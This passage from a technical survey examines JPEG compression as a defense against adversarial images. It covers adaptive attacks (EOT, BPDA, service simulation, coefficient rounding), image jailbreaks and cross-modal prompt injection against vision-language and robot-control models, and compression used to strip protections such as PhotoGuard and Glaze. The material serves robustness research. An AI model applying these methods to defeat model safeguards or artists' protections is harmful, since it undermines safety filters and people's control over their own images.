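For small changes, an FGSM step raises the loss by roughly the sum of each gradient times the change to that pixel.

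| Gradient the attacker follows | Changes to the pixels | Rise in loss at quality 20 | Rise in loss at quality 80 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality 20 | +1, −1, +1 | 8 | −2 | 3 |
| Quality 80 | +1, +1, −1 | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| Average | +1, −1, −1 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

If the classifier makes a mistake once the loss has risen by 4, an image designed for one JPEG quality causes a mistake only at that quality. The image designed for the average causes a mistake at both, although it raises the loss less at each quality than an image designed for that quality alone.

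Shin and Song had also attacked several JPEG quality settings at once, but they gave more weight to the settings at which the image did not yet fool the classifier. EOT averages over the settings, weighting each by how often the defense uses it. The software library *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) includes a wrapper that does this averaging for any set of random transformations.

An attacker who uses EOT generally needs a larger perturbation, because the image must survive a wider range of transformations. But a random defense gives the attacker a new chance with every submission. An image that works on half of the random draws has an 87.5% chance of succeeding at least once in three tries.

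### SHIELD against attackers who knew more

Cornelius, Das and colleagues, including several of SHIELD's designers, attacked SHIELD with an averaging method of this kind in *The Efficacy of SHIELD under Different Threat Models* (2019). They compressed the whole image at each of the four qualities with Shin and Song's differentiable JPEG, gave each version to all four networks, and averaged the 16 sets of label scores. They then ran 20 steps of PGD at ε = 16/255 on 1,000 ImageNet images, targeting the label to which the attacked model assigned the lowest probability.

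| What the attacker knew | Accuracy | Targeted success |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 63.3% | – |
| Only the type of network (static attack) | 38.1% | 0% |
| The defense and its settings, but none of the networks' weights | 21.4% | 0% |
| The defense, its settings and the weights of all four networks | 1.7% | 64.3% |

In the third row, the attackers trained four networks of their own on compressed images and attacked those. They could make SHIELD misclassify images but couldn't choose the wrong label it assigned. Attackers who knew the weights of just one of SHIELD's networks lowered accuracy about as far, to 20.3% on average.

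The attack succeeded without simulating the random patchwork, so the enormous number of possible combinations gave little protection. Simulation was probably unnecessary because JPEG compresses blocks almost independently. Each block of the patchwork therefore looks much like the same block in one of the four uniformly compressed images, and a perturbation that works at all four qualities is likely to work when they are mixed.

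Cornelius and colleagues suspected that the four networks were too similar because Das and colleagues had retrained all of them from the same starting network. They trained four new ones from scratch, which reduced the average similarity of the networks' weights from 0.64 to 0.42 on a scale where 1 means identical. The full-knowledge attack then produced the attacker's chosen label on 48.9% of images instead of 64.3%. Accuracy was still only 2.2%, so the change made it harder for the attacker to control which wrong label the networks gave but did not make errors less common.

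Cornelius and colleagues also found a mistake in SHIELD's original evaluation code, which cropped the center of every image. Cropping was meant only for training, and the attacks did not account for it. It contributed significantly to the published robustness, which fits Guo and colleagues' finding that cropping works especially well against static attacks. Cornelius and colleagues left cropping out, which may partly explain why they measured lower accuracy on clean images.

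### Feature Distillation: rounding for a network

JPEG's standard quantization table is designed around what people can see. In *Feature Distillation*, Liu and colleagues designed one for classifiers. They measured FGSM perturbations and found them spread almost randomly over all 64 DCT frequencies. The standard table rounds low frequencies finely, which leaves much of the perturbation in place, and rounds high frequencies coarsely, which removes detail that a network may use.

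Their method first measures how much each of the 64 coefficients varies from block to block in a set of clean images. They reasoned that frequencies whose coefficients vary more carry more information for the network, so the 15 frequencies with the largest standard deviations get a rounding step of 20 and the other 49 get a step of 30. By comparison, the brightness steps at JPEG quality 50 range from 10 to 121.

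The step sizes follow from the perturbation budget. Changing every pixel in a block by up to ε gray levels moves a coefficient by at most 8ε. If the coefficient starts in the middle of a rounding interval, rounding with a step larger than 16ε always returns it to its original value. A step of 20 is enough for changes of up to 1.25 gray levels, and a step of 30 is enough for changes of up to almost 1.9.

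Most coefficients don't start in the middle of an interval, so Liu and colleagues proposed two versions. The one-pass version rounds the image when the classifier's owner receives it. The two-pass version also rounds it beforehand, for instance in the camera. Consider a coefficient of 14, a step of 20 and an attacker who lowers the coefficient by 8:

- With one pass, the attacker turns 14 into 6, which rounds to 0. The clean image would have given 20.
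- With two passes, the camera first rounds 14 to 20. The attacker lowers it to 12, and the second pass rounds it back to 20.

By this arithmetic, the two-pass version should stop even an attacker who knows the defense, as long as the perturbation stays below the limit. But the calculation is for an attacker who starts with an image the defender has already rounded. An attacker who uploads their own photograph can choose one with coefficients near the rounding edges.

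Liu and colleagues tested static attacks on MobileNet, with 100 images per attack. They compared their method with JPEG at quality 90 because they allowed accuracy on clean images to fall by no more than one point.

| Defense | Clean images | FGSM | I-FGSM | Carlini-Wagner L2 | Carlini-Wagner L0 | Average of six attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5% | 0% | 0% | 10% | 0% | 3.5% |
| JPEG, quality 90 | 69% | 5% | 9% | 68% | 5% | 21.3% |
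| Feature Distillation, one pass | 68.5% | 13% | 35% | 86% | 61% | 56% |

The two-pass version averaged 91%, under its assumption about where the attacker starts.

For the adaptive test, they attacked the one-pass version on Inception v3 with 100 iterations of BPDA:

| Defense | Clean images | Under BPDA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 0% |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 74% | 0% |
| JPEG, quality 20 | 68% | 34% |
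| Feature Distillation, original steps | 77% | 10% |
| Feature Distillation, doubled steps | 76% | 42% |
| Feature Distillation, tripled steps | 74% | 60% |

The abstract reports about 60% accuracy under BPDA and a loss of about 1% on clean images, but these figures come from different versions. Tripling the steps gave the 60% but lowered accuracy on clean images by four points, while the version that lost one point kept only 10% accuracy under attack.

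Feature Distillation still balanced accuracy on clean and attacked images better than JPEG in this test, since JPEG at quality 20 lost ten percentage points on clean images and reached only 34% under attack. But as with JPEG at quality 10, a longer attack or a better substitute for rounding might considerably lower Feature Distillation's 60% accuracy under attack.

In *Countering Adversarial Examples*, Zhang and Gao later found that Feature Distillation gave almost no protection against BPDA. After 1,000 iterations against Inception-v4, accuracy was 2% with Feature Distillation and 1% with JPEG at quality 75. They did not state which step sizes they used, so the result doesn't directly contradict the figure for tripled steps. Feature Distillation also had little advantage over JPEG in their static tests on a ResNet-50. Against I-FGSM at ε = 4, it scored 53.3% and JPEG scored 50.0%, but it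 was one point worse on clean images.

Zhang and Gao proposed a different redesign, which skips JPEG's color conversion, rounds red, green and blue directly, and combines five networks, four of them retrained on compressed images with added noise. It kept 60% accuracy under BPDA, but that figure probably overstates the protection. Zhang and Gao argued that an attacker could hardly find one function that approximates five different transformations. However, Cornelius and colleagues had already shown with SHIELD that an attacker can approximate each transformation separately and average the results.

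Other redesigns were tested only against static attacks, which do not adapt to the defense. Aydemir and colleagues tested JPEG2000, which replaces JPEG's cosine transform with wavelets, on pre-made adversarial images. Liu and colleagues describe its performance as better than JPEG's but still far from satisfactory. Pixel deflection, a method by Prakash and colleagues that replaces some pixels and smooths the image, did well against attackers who knew the classifier but not the defense.

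### Attackers who can only query the defense

An attacker can adapt to a defense without access to its internals. In *Beware the Black-Box*, Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020) gave their attacker some or all of the classifier's training images and let it submit images to the defended system and read the labels. The attacker used the system to label the training images, trained a substitute network on them, and attacked the substitute. The substitute thus learned the effects of both the defense and the classifier, so the attacker did not need a gradient through the compression.

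Mahmood and colleagues compared each defense with an undefended network under the same kind of attack. On CIFAR-10, Feature Distillation outperformed the undefended network only when the attacker had all the training images, and then by 13.8 percentage points. When the attacker had fewer, it performed about the same as the undefended network or worse. On Fashion-MNIST, it always performed worse. It also lowered accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images by 21 points. These results are weak evidence about ImageNet, for which Liu and colleagues had designed the method, because a CIFAR-10 image contains only 16 blocks and Mahmood's group had to choose new step sizes.

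The same study tested BaRT, the random sequence of transformations that Sitawarin and colleagues later attacked with gradients. With ten transformation groups on CIFAR-10, BaRT lowered clean accuracy from 93% to about 48%, and in most tests it labeled fewer adversarial images correctly than the undefended network did. With six groups on Fashion-MNIST, it raised accuracy on adversarial images by more than 25 points but lowered clean accuracy by 15 points.

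ComDefend, another defense in the study, replaces JPEG with two neural networks. The first compresses each 24-bit pixel to 12 bits. The defense then adds random noise to the compressed version, and the second network rebuilds the image. The defended system performed about the same as an undefended one on CIFAR-10 and 8.8 points better on average on Fashion-MNIST. Mahmood and colleagues suggest that the gain may come just from adding layers, since attacks often transfer less well to more complex networks.

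### Learned codecs

Neural networks can now compress photographs into much smaller files than JPEG while keeping them natural-looking. These learned codecs are trained to keep what people notice, so they might discard an adversarial perturbation without making the image unlike those the classifier was trained on.

Räber, Plesner and colleagues (2025), in *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models*, tested two learned codecs, HiFiC and ELIC. HiFiC's training includes a second network that judges whether the rebuilt image looks real. Räber and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer with 10 steps of I-FGSM on Imagenette, a dataset whose ten classes are easy to tell apart. The static attack used only the classifier's gradient. The adaptive attack also computed gradients through the codec, which is straightforward because the codec is a neural network. The paper calls these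 attacks "black-box" and "white-box", although both attackers know the classifier.

| Codec | Bits per pixel | ResNet-50: static, ε = 8 | ResNet-50: adaptive, ε = 4 | ResNet-50: adaptive, ε = 8 | Transformer: static, ε = 8 | Transformer: adaptive, ε = 4 | Transformer: adaptive, ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 4.0% | – | – | 0.6% | – | – |
| JPEG, quality 25 | 0.78 | 98.5% | 29.0% | 21.0% | 56.5% | 11.4% | 4.1% |
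| HiFiC | 0.15 | 96.2% | 37.9% | 20.1% | 98.4% | 26.2% | 8.0% |
| ELIC | 0.14 | 98.1% | 53.8% | 29.3% | 96.8% | 50.0% | 19.6% |

On the transformer, much of the learned codecs' large apparent advantage over JPEG against static attacks depends on the JPEG setting. At quality 10, JPEG kept 92.5% accuracy under the same attack and 99.2% on clean images, though it still used about three times as many bits as the learned codecs.

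Sending gradients through the codec removed most of the protection. ELIC protected best, but even with it, half of the transformer's answers were already wrong at a budget of four gray levels. These attacks took only 10 steps, and a longer attack might do better against ELIC and HiFiC, since 400 steps had nearly eliminated JPEG's protection in the group's other study. Räber and colleagues repeated the comparison on 1,000 images from the full ImageNet and saw the same general pattern, with lower accuracy throughout.

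Räber and colleagues also compressed each image several times in a row, with gradients passing through every round. After five rounds of JPEG, a ResNet-50 labeled more than 90% of Imagenette images correctly at ε = 8, compared with 21% after one round. Seven rounds of HiFiC or ELIC gave about 40%. They concluded that repeated compression makes the defense much stronger.

Vanishing gradients are a more likely explanation for the JPEG result. Suppose the attacker uses the cubic substitute, and a coefficient lies 0.4 of a step from its rounded value. In the first round, the substitute has a slope of 0.48 and moves the coefficient to within 0.064 of a step. In the second, the slope is only 0.012. If nothing else disturbs the coefficient between rounds, the product of the slopes is about 10⁻⁹ after three rounds and 10⁻⁹⁴ after five. 32-bit floating-point arithmetic rounds the second product to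 zero, and I-FGSM leaves the image unchanged when the gradient is zero.

An attacker could avoid this by computing the gradient through one round and treating the others as the identity function. Räber and colleagues did not report such an attack. It would probably work well, because a second round at the same quality changes an image much less than the first, and Kurakin and colleagues had found that repeated compression undid attacks about as often as a single round. Räber and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only gradient-based attacks.

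Learned codecs can also be attacked. According to the survey *End-to-End Learned Image Coding* (2026), attackers have used gradients through a codec to make it reconstruct images badly, and perturbations made for one codec can work on others. *Toward Sub-1 kB Identity-Preserving Face Compression* (2026) raises the concern that, in face recognition, a codec chosen because it preserves a person's identity might also preserve perturbations that older codecs would erase.

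Researchers who defend learned codecs have begun to assume that attackers know the defense. *Fast Test-Time Refinement for Robust Learned Image Compression* (2026) criticizes an earlier defense whose designers tested it only against attackers unaware of it. The paper's own tests include BPDA and a second adaptive attack, on the grounds that attackers can look up the design of a standard codec.

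## Perturbations made to survive unknown compression

Websites usually compress uploaded photographs again and may also resize or sharpen them. The uploader rarely knows the settings. Shin and Song's combined attack therefore covered a short list of likely JPEG qualities. Later attackers chose the contents of the JPEG file themselves, measured what a service does to images, or built perturbations that depend less on the quality setting.

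### Choosing the rounded coefficients directly

Bonnet, Furon and Bas (2022) point out in *Generating Adversarial Images in Quantized Domains* that many attacks produce fractional pixel values, which often stop fooling the classifier once a program rounds them to save an ordinary image or a JPEG. Their method takes the output of any white-box attack and searches for the closest whole-number pixel values or JPEG coefficients that still fool the classifier. They report that this rounding adds no distortion.

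Shi, Li and colleagues (2021), in *On Generating JPEG Adversarial Images*, had already used the classifier's gradient to choose JPEG's whole numbers. Sielmann (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defense based on JPEG Coefficients*, describes the faster of their two methods:

1. Run an ordinary attack, such as FGSM or I-FGSM, on the pixels.
2. Compute the DCT coefficients and divide each by its quantization step, without rounding.
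3. Compute the gradient of the classifier's loss for each coefficient, which shows whether a higher or a lower value would help the attack.
4. If the nearest whole number lies in the helpful direction, round to it.
5. Score the remaining coefficients, round a chosen share with the highest scores in the helpful direction, and round the rest to the nearest whole number.

The score is

τ = |g| / ((f₊ − f₋) · q)²

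Here g is the gradient, q is the quantization step, and f₊ and f₋ are the distances to the next whole number above and below. The denominator is the square of the extra rounding error that the attacker accepts by not choosing the nearest number. Suppose that raising any of these three coefficients would help the attack equally, with g = 1:

| Coefficient | Step | Ordinary rounding gives | Attacker's rounding gives | Extra error | Score |
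|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 40 | 0.0006 |
| 20 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 10 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 2 | 0.25 |

Like the cubic substitute for rounding, the score favors coefficients close to a rounding boundary. It also favors coefficients with small quantization steps, which JPEG mostly uses at low frequencies. Shi and colleagues' second method rounds iteratively and adds a penalty for distortion.

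This approach works best if the recipient opens the attacker's file unchanged. A service that compresses the image again can undo the attacker's choices. For example, if the attacker sets a lowest-frequency coefficient to 8 at quality 75, recompression at quality 25 rounds it to 0, because the quantization step at that quality is 32. Resizing also moves the image off the original 8-by-8 grid.

Shi and colleagues report low distortion, but Sielmann retested the faster method and disagrees. Sielmann measured distortion with LPIPS, which compares two images by a neural network's internal features, weighted to fit human judgments. The LPIPS distance was already large at ε = 0, when the rounding was the only change, and especially large at low JPEG qualities. Shi and colleagues had relied on ε and PSNR, and ε doesn't count the changes that rounding makes. Sielmann did confirm that the rounding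 helped perturbations survive compression.

Sielmann's own attack, also described in Sielmann and Stelldinger (2024), *Adversarial perturbations straight on JPEG coefficients*, changes the JPEG coefficients directly rather than altering pixels first. The limit on each coefficient's change is proportional to the coefficient's size, and the attacker can give some frequencies more weight than others. The version that Sielmann compared with earlier attacks changes only brightness, concentrates on medium frequencies and leaves coefficients of zero unchanged.

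The comparison used images made on one network to attack another whose inputs were first compressed with JPEG at quality 50. At most settings, Shin and Song's combined attack did better when the perceived change was small, and Sielmann's did better when it was larger. Sielmann's attack was clearly better when the target network's inputs weren't compressed. It was also faster, taking 72 seconds for the CIFAR-10 test set compared with 218 seconds for the combined attack, which needs a gradient for every quality at each step.

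### Imitating a social network

An attacker can find out how a service processes images by uploading test images. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Generating Robust Adversarial Examples against Online Social Networks (OSNs)*, uploaded images to Facebook and the Chinese services WeChat and QQ, then compared them with the downloaded versions. Earlier researchers had found that Facebook shrinks images larger than 2,048 pixels, applies an enhancement filter that varies with the image, and saves the result as a JPEG. A JPEG file contains its own quantization table, so the group could calculate the quality setting of each download. The most common settings were 92 on Facebook, 85 on QQ and 58 on WeChat.

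They then trained a neural network to turn an uploaded image into its downloaded version. A U-Net learned to reproduce the filter and other unknown steps, and a JPEG layer with Shin and Song's cubic rounding compressed the result at the service's most common quality. About 3,000 image pairs were enough, since using 5,000 brought almost no further improvement.

With S for the simulated service, C for the classifier and L for its loss, the attacker raises

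λ · L(C(x′), y) + (1 − λ) · L(C(S(x′)), y)

The first term makes the image adversarial before uploading, and the second makes it adversarial afterward. The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, sets their relative weight.

They tested the adversarial images by uploading them to the real services, downloading them and giving them to standard classifiers. They did not test the services' own image-recognition systems. Their attacker knew the classifier completely. The table shows success rates against VGG-19, an ImageNet classifier, before and after the upload. The JPEG-only rows use the cubic approximation without the learned part.

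| Attack | Facebook: before, after | WeChat: before, after | QQ: before, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner L2 | 100%, 12% | 100%, 22% | 100%, 20% |
| Carlini-Wagner L2, JPEG only | 14.5%, 65% | 35%, 47% | 60%, 43% |
| Carlini-Wagner L2, simulated service | 100%, 70% | 100%, 65% | 100%, 60% |
| PGD | 98%, 45% | 100%, 20% | 100%, 8% |
| PGD, JPEG only | 68.5%, 89.5% | 52%, 58% | 54%, 26% |
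| PGD, simulated service | 99%, 93% | 92%, 64% | 100%, 60% |

PGD could change each pixel by up to one gray level on Facebook, three on WeChat and two on QQ. Because the services limit uploads, the tests used only 200 images on Facebook, 100 on WeChat and 50 on QQ, where a single image changes the result by two percentage points.

Most ordinary attacks that worked before upload failed afterward, and a new attack that simulated the service's processing recovered many of those successes. On Facebook, attacks designed to survive only JPEG compression worked almost as well as the new attack after upload, but much worse before it. Shin and Song had seen the same weakness in attacks designed for a single JPEG quality, and corrected it by including the uncompressed image when crafting the attack. Part of the new attack's advantage therefore comes from aiming to fool the classifier both before and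 after upload, not from a better simulation.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues also built their simulation one part at a time, testing PGD on a ResNet-50. Ordinary PGD succeeded on 43.5% of images after they passed through Facebook. Adding a plain U-Net raised this to 56%, and having the U-Net predict only the changes to the image raised it to 60.5%. Adding the JPEG layer raised it to 88.5%. Modeling JPEG explicitly helped most, although the hidden filter had been the main reason for using a neural network.

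An attack built for one service transferred poorly to the others. With a budget of one gray level, the PGD attack built for Facebook succeeded on 93% of images there, but only 25% on WeChat and 26% on QQ, compared with 19.5% and 21% for ordinary PGD. The Carlini-Wagner version transferred better, succeeding on 37.5% of images on WeChat and 46.5% on QQ, compared with 16.5% and 12% for the ordinary Carlini-Wagner attack.

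Transforming the images again after download also helped the defender. When Liu and Zhou's group applied JPEG at quality 75 to the downloaded images, PGD's success rate against the ResNet-50 fell from 88.5% to 39.5%. Bit-depth reduction lowered it to 41.5%. The attack was static in this respect, because it was designed for Facebook's processing but not for a second transformation.

### Searching for the right quality

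Soares de Souza and colleagues look for a small change that still fools the classifier after the image is compressed. Their attack builds on Carlini-Wagner and uses a differentiable version of JPEG. It queries the target system once per image and searches for the best JPEG quality to optimize for, instead of computing gradients at several qualities throughout.

They tested the attack with simulated compression and full knowledge of the classifier:

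| Attack | Average distortion | Success at quality 70 | Quality 80 | Quality 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.067 | 6.1% | 10.9% | 22.1% |
| With differentiable JPEG at one fixed quality | 0.068 | 13.1% | 66.4% | 11.5% |
| With the quality search | 0.121 | 64.2% | 66.2% | 66.3% |

The perturbations were evidently made for a fixed JPEG quality of 80. At quality 90, they were only half as effective as perturbations made without accounting for compression, even though quality 90 compresses the image less. This fits the earlier arithmetic, in which a change that crosses a rounding boundary at one quality can disappear at another.

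The search made success almost equal at all three qualities but increased the average distortion by 77%. At quality 80, which matched the fixed attack's setting, the extra distortion brought no gain. Soares de Souza and colleagues expect their search to need less computation than an attack on several qualities at once, but they leave the timing comparison and other formats, such as JPEG2000, to future work.

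*CAA Toward Camouflaged and Transferable Adversarial Examples* describes images that become adversarial only when the target system rescales or JPEG-compresses them. Until then, a classifier or detector processes them as normal images, so a defender who checks an image before compressing it could miss the attack.

### Smoothing without a quality setting

Perturbations with little fine detail should lose less to JPEG at any quality. Guo, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Improving the JPEG-Resistance of Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition by Interpolation Smoothing*, apply this idea to impersonation, in which an attacker alters a photograph of one person so that a face-recognition system matches it to another. Their method needs no information about the compression. It repeats three steps ten times:

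1. Shrink the image to half its width and height.
2. Change each value by one gray level, in the direction that brings the system's description of the face closer to the victim's.
3. Enlarge the image to its original size.

The resizing uses bilinear interpolation, which calculates each new pixel from its four nearest neighbors. Shrinking the image in step 1 removes a one-pixel checkerboard by averaging its light and dark pixels, but leaves a broad change in brightness intact. It also blurs the photograph itself, so the finished image can differ from the original by more than the perturbation alone.

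Guo and Zhou's group made the adversarial images on one face-recognition model and tested them on others, using 1,000 pairs of faces from CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits. They simulated the compression instead of using a commercial service. The table compares I-FGSM with and without smoothing, at ε = 10.

| JPEG quality | IR152: ordinary, smoothed | MobileFace: ordinary, smoothed | FaceNet: ordinary, smoothed |
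|---|---|---|---|
| No compression | 40.3%, 56.3% | 84.1%, 88.7% | 15.4%, 23.2% |
| 75 | 35.3%, 54.4% | 77.6%, 86.6% | 13.6%, 21.0% |
| 50 | 31.1%, 49.0% | 73.6%, 81.5% | 12.7%, 18.3% |
| 25 | 22.9%, 33.9% | 58.4%, 69.2% | 9.7%, 15.1% |

Smoothing helped in every comparison, but much of the gain was already present before compression. Guo, Zhou and colleagues attribute that part of the gain to better transfer between models, since resizing makes the images used in the attack more varied.

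The share of an attack's success rate that remains after compression measures JPEG resistance better than the raw success rate does. At quality 75, the smoothed attack kept 91% to 98% of its uncompressed success rate, compared with 88% to 92% for ordinary I-FGSM. At quality 25, the smoothed attack kept 60% to 78% and I-FGSM kept 57% to 69%. Smoothing helps perturbations survive JPEG, but by less than the raw success rates suggest.

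Adding smoothing to an attack that randomly varies the image at each step produced the largest gain. The attack's success rate against FaceNet at quality 25 rose from 4.2% to 32.0%. On a second face dataset, Labeled Faces in the Wild, the same change raised the rate from 27.0% to 35.2%.

### Surviving compression and staying invisible

JPEG keeps the changes that people see most easily, so a perturbation that survives it is also more likely to be visible. A coefficient that starts at zero has to move by more than half a quantization step, which for a pattern at one frequency means a root-mean-square strength of more than one-sixteenth of the step. In gray levels, the thresholds for four brightness patterns are:

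| Quality | Uniform shift (frequency 0, 0) | Coarse pattern (2, 2) | Finer pattern (4, 4) | Finest pattern (7, 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.1 | 3.1 |
| 50 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 4.3 | 6.2 |
| 25 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 8.5 | 12.4 |

A coarse pattern can survive JPEG compression at about one-sixth the strength the finest pattern needs. But JPEG's quantization steps are small at the frequencies where people notice small changes. If the steps matched visibility perfectly, the weakest surviving pattern would be equally noticeable at every frequency, and the attacker would gain nothing by choosing coarse patterns.

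Sielmann compared attacks by how often they succeeded for a given LPIPS distance. On CIFAR-10, high-frequency changes were the most efficient against an ordinary network, but medium-frequency changes were the most efficient when images were compressed with JPEG at quality 50 before reaching the network. On ImageNet, medium-frequency changes were the most efficient even without compression, and JPEG at quality 50 gave almost no protection against medium- and low-frequency attacks.

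Sielmann found that attacks on red, green and blue values often left visible colored noise, much of which chroma subsampling removes. Changing only brightness avoided this noise. However, changing the DCT coefficients directly sometimes left visible 8-by-8 blocks, especially when the attack concentrated on the lowest frequencies.

*MetaCloak-JPEG*, the method for protecting photographs, measures both sides of the trade-off between surviving compression and staying close to the original image. At quality 50, JPEG retained about 95% of the strength of the lowest-frequency coefficients but only 15% to 20% at the highest frequencies. The method learned to favor low and middle frequencies, and its finished perturbation still changed 97% of the pixels, by 5.35 gray levels on average. The protected image had a PSNR of 32.7 decibels, which corresponds to a typical difference of about 6 gray levels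 from the original.

An unknown JPEG quality makes the trade-off harder. The attacker has to prepare for the heaviest plausible compression, and the image carries that larger perturbation even if the service compresses lightly. Liu and Zhou's tests show how much larger the perturbation can be. Their Carlini-Wagner images for Facebook differed from the originals by an average L2 distance of 0.60, while those for WeChat, which compresses much more heavily, differed by 2.94. Even so, the attack succeeded slightly less often after upload to WeChat, at 65% compared with 70% for Facebook.

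### Vision-language models

A vision-language model takes images and text, and can answer questions about a picture or, in some versions, control a robot. Researchers who attack these models often run the finished images through JPEG or bit-depth reduction to see whether the attack survives, which tests only static attacks, meaning those not tailored to the defense.

*Benign-to-Toxic Jailbreaking* (2025) includes a JPEG test of an earlier kind of jailbreak, an image that makes a model comply with harmful requests. The model was InstructBLIP, which dates from 2023. The table shows how often the model complied on three sets of requests:

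| Requests | Ordinary image | Adversarial image | Adversarial image after JPEG, quality 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 62.1% | 77.9% | 60.8% |
| HarmBench | 56.3% | 73.7% | 66.7% |
| JailbreakBench | 63.0% | 70.3% | 66.7% |

The paper concludes that compression made this attack nearly ineffective, but that holds only for AdvBench. On the other two sets, the compressed image kept half or more of the attack's effect. At quality 95, compression made little difference even on AdvBench, where compliance was 75.3%. The model also complied with most requests when the image was ordinary, so JPEG could at best reduce compliance to that already high rate.

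JPEG gave a larger benefit in *PDA* (2026), which is mainly about a defense that asks the model several versions of a question and combines its answers. Under PGD attacks at ε = 2/255, JPEG raised the score from 0.25 to 0.51 on ImageNet-D and from 0.45 to 0.68 on VQA-v2, a set of questions about photographs. Adding PDA raised the scores to 0.61 and 0.77.

*PDA* classes the attack as white-box, but the size of the gain suggests the attacker did not account for the compression. Räber and colleagues' adaptive attack had overcome JPEG almost completely at the same budget. They tested an image classifier, and a vision-language model may respond differently. Still, their result is a reason not to treat 0.51 or 0.68 as the protection JPEG would give against an informed attacker.

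Attacks that must work on models the attacker has never seen tend to survive bit-depth reduction better than they survive JPEG compression. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) reports average success of around 40% after bit-depth reduction and 29% after JPEG. It describes the benefit of bit-depth reduction as marginal and suggests that this defense can't easily remove perturbations that follow the image's content. Success after JPEG ranged from 8% to 74% across models. Cleaning the images with a diffusion model worked better than JPEG on average, but the attack still succeeded 54% of the time on one model, OpenFlamingo.

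*On Success and Simplicity* (2026) tested attacks that alter both an image and its accompanying text, on systems that match pictures with descriptions. JPEG and bit-depth reduction, which can't repair altered text, performed poorly. Defenses that replaced or deleted the altered words helped most, but they had an unrealistic advantage because the defender in these tests knew which words the attacker had changed.

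The result also depends on the task. *A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models with Image-Only Perturbation* (2026) uses altered images to make a model follow the attacker's instructions instead of the user's. The perturbations were made on a version of MiniGPT-4. After JPEG compression, the attack's success rate on that model was 8%, 22% and 28% on three datasets. On InstructBLIP, which the attacker had not used, it ranged from 6% to 36%.

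The trade-off between survival and invisibility changes when an attacker stops limiting pixel changes. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) uses a diffusion model to make "unrestricted" adversarial images for two robot-control models, OpenVLA and π0-FAST. After JPEG compression at quality 10, the attack succeeded in 90% of trials on OpenVLA and 100% on π0-FAST, compared with 23% and 14% on clean images. Under bit-depth reduction and added noise, it succeeded in 98% to 100% of trials. Compression and rounding remove small, fine changes, but an unrestricted attack can alter larger features that the robot needs to see.

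## Compression used to remove protective perturbations

Artists and private individuals also add adversarial perturbations to their own pictures, hoping to stop AI models from editing them convincingly or learning anything useful from them. Anyone who wants to use such a picture anyway can try compressing it first. JPEG compression, which earlier researchers used to defend classifiers, helps them get around the protection.

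Sandoval-Segura, Geiping and Goldstein (2023), in *JPEG Compressed Images Can Bypass Protections Against AI Editing*, point out that an owner must publish a protected image before others try to remove the perturbation, whereas someone attacking a classifier can study its defense before making the image. Anyone who downloads the protected image can try every removal method, including ones developed after it was published. Because the owner can't change copies that other people have already saved, a better protection tool helps only with future images. Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, note that older, weakly protected pictures make imitation much easier.

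Someone may compress an image without intending to remove a protective perturbation. Sandoval-Segura's group gives the example of a computer that saves a screenshot as a JPEG by default.

### Protection from AI editing

PhotoGuard, a tool that Salman and colleagues released in 2023, protects pictures from editing with Stable Diffusion, an open image generator. Stable Diffusion first encodes a picture as a smaller array of numbers, called its latent, and does its editing there. One version of PhotoGuard uses PGD to find a perturbation δ that makes the picture's latent resemble that of a plain gray image:

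minimize ‖E(x + δ) − z_gray‖², with every change in δ at most ε

Here E is the encoder. A second version targets the whole editing process and pushes the finished edit toward a chosen image. Computing gradients through every step of the generator would take too much memory, so this version computes them through only four.

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues used Stable Diffusion to edit a photograph of a dog on grass so that the dog appeared in heavy rain and mud. When the encoder version of PhotoGuard protected the photograph, the edit did not preserve the original dog, and a front paw blended into some kind of foam. After JPEG compression of the protected photograph at quality 65, the edit preserved the dog and looked much like an edit of the unprotected photograph.

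They then varied the JPEG quality. The perturbation aimed at the encoder stopped working somewhere between quality 95 and 85, and the one aimed at the whole process between 85 and 75. Saving a picture at libjpeg's default quality of 75 might therefore be enough to defeat either one. These thresholds are rough because they are based on a few example pictures without scores.

Gaussian blur, median filters, rotations and flips did not restore normal editing of protected images. Blurring should have worked if the perturbation were mainly fine detail, but blurring also removed much of the subject, so its failure doesn't show which frequencies matter.

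*When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?* (2025) examines how JPEG affects perturbations that protect images against textual inversion, a way of teaching a generator a new subject from a few pictures. Before compression, most pixel changes lay near the positive or negative limit of the perturbation budget. Afterward they formed a bell curve around zero. JPEG's rounding errors could produce much of that curve, so it doesn't prove that the perturbation was removed. The latents are better evidence. Some protections had made the latents' high frequencies too strong and others had made them too weak, and JPEG brought all of them closer to the pattern expected in the generator's latents.

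### Protection from imitation

A forger can fine-tune an image generator on a few of an artist's works to produce new pictures in the same style. Glaze and Mist are meant to prevent this by changing the latents of the published works. Anti-DreamBooth, designed for photographs of people, instead makes the generator worse at removing noise from the protected pictures, the task it is trained on during fine-tuning.

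Glaze's developers tested JPEG at only three quality settings, all between 10 and 20. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues object that compression this heavy can damage a picture enough to remove the style by itself. A failed imitation would then be weak evidence that the perturbation works. They recommend testing milder settings, between 65 and 95.

Glaze's makers also tried JPEG followed by an AI upscaler, which enlarges a picture and fills in detail, and reported that the protection held. Hönig and colleagues found that the upscaler magnified the artifacts JPEG had left. The upscaler had been trained on pictures with added Gaussian noise, so Hönig's group added Gaussian noise instead of using JPEG. This "noisy upscaling" removed the protections without leaving visible artifacts.

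They tested it on five historical and five contemporary artists, fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 18 protected works by each. Five paid online workers judged each pair of pictures, one from this model and one from a model fine-tuned on the unprotected works. The success rate is the share of votes for the picture from the model fine-tuned on protected works, so 50% means the protection made no difference. The table averages the votes on quality and on style.

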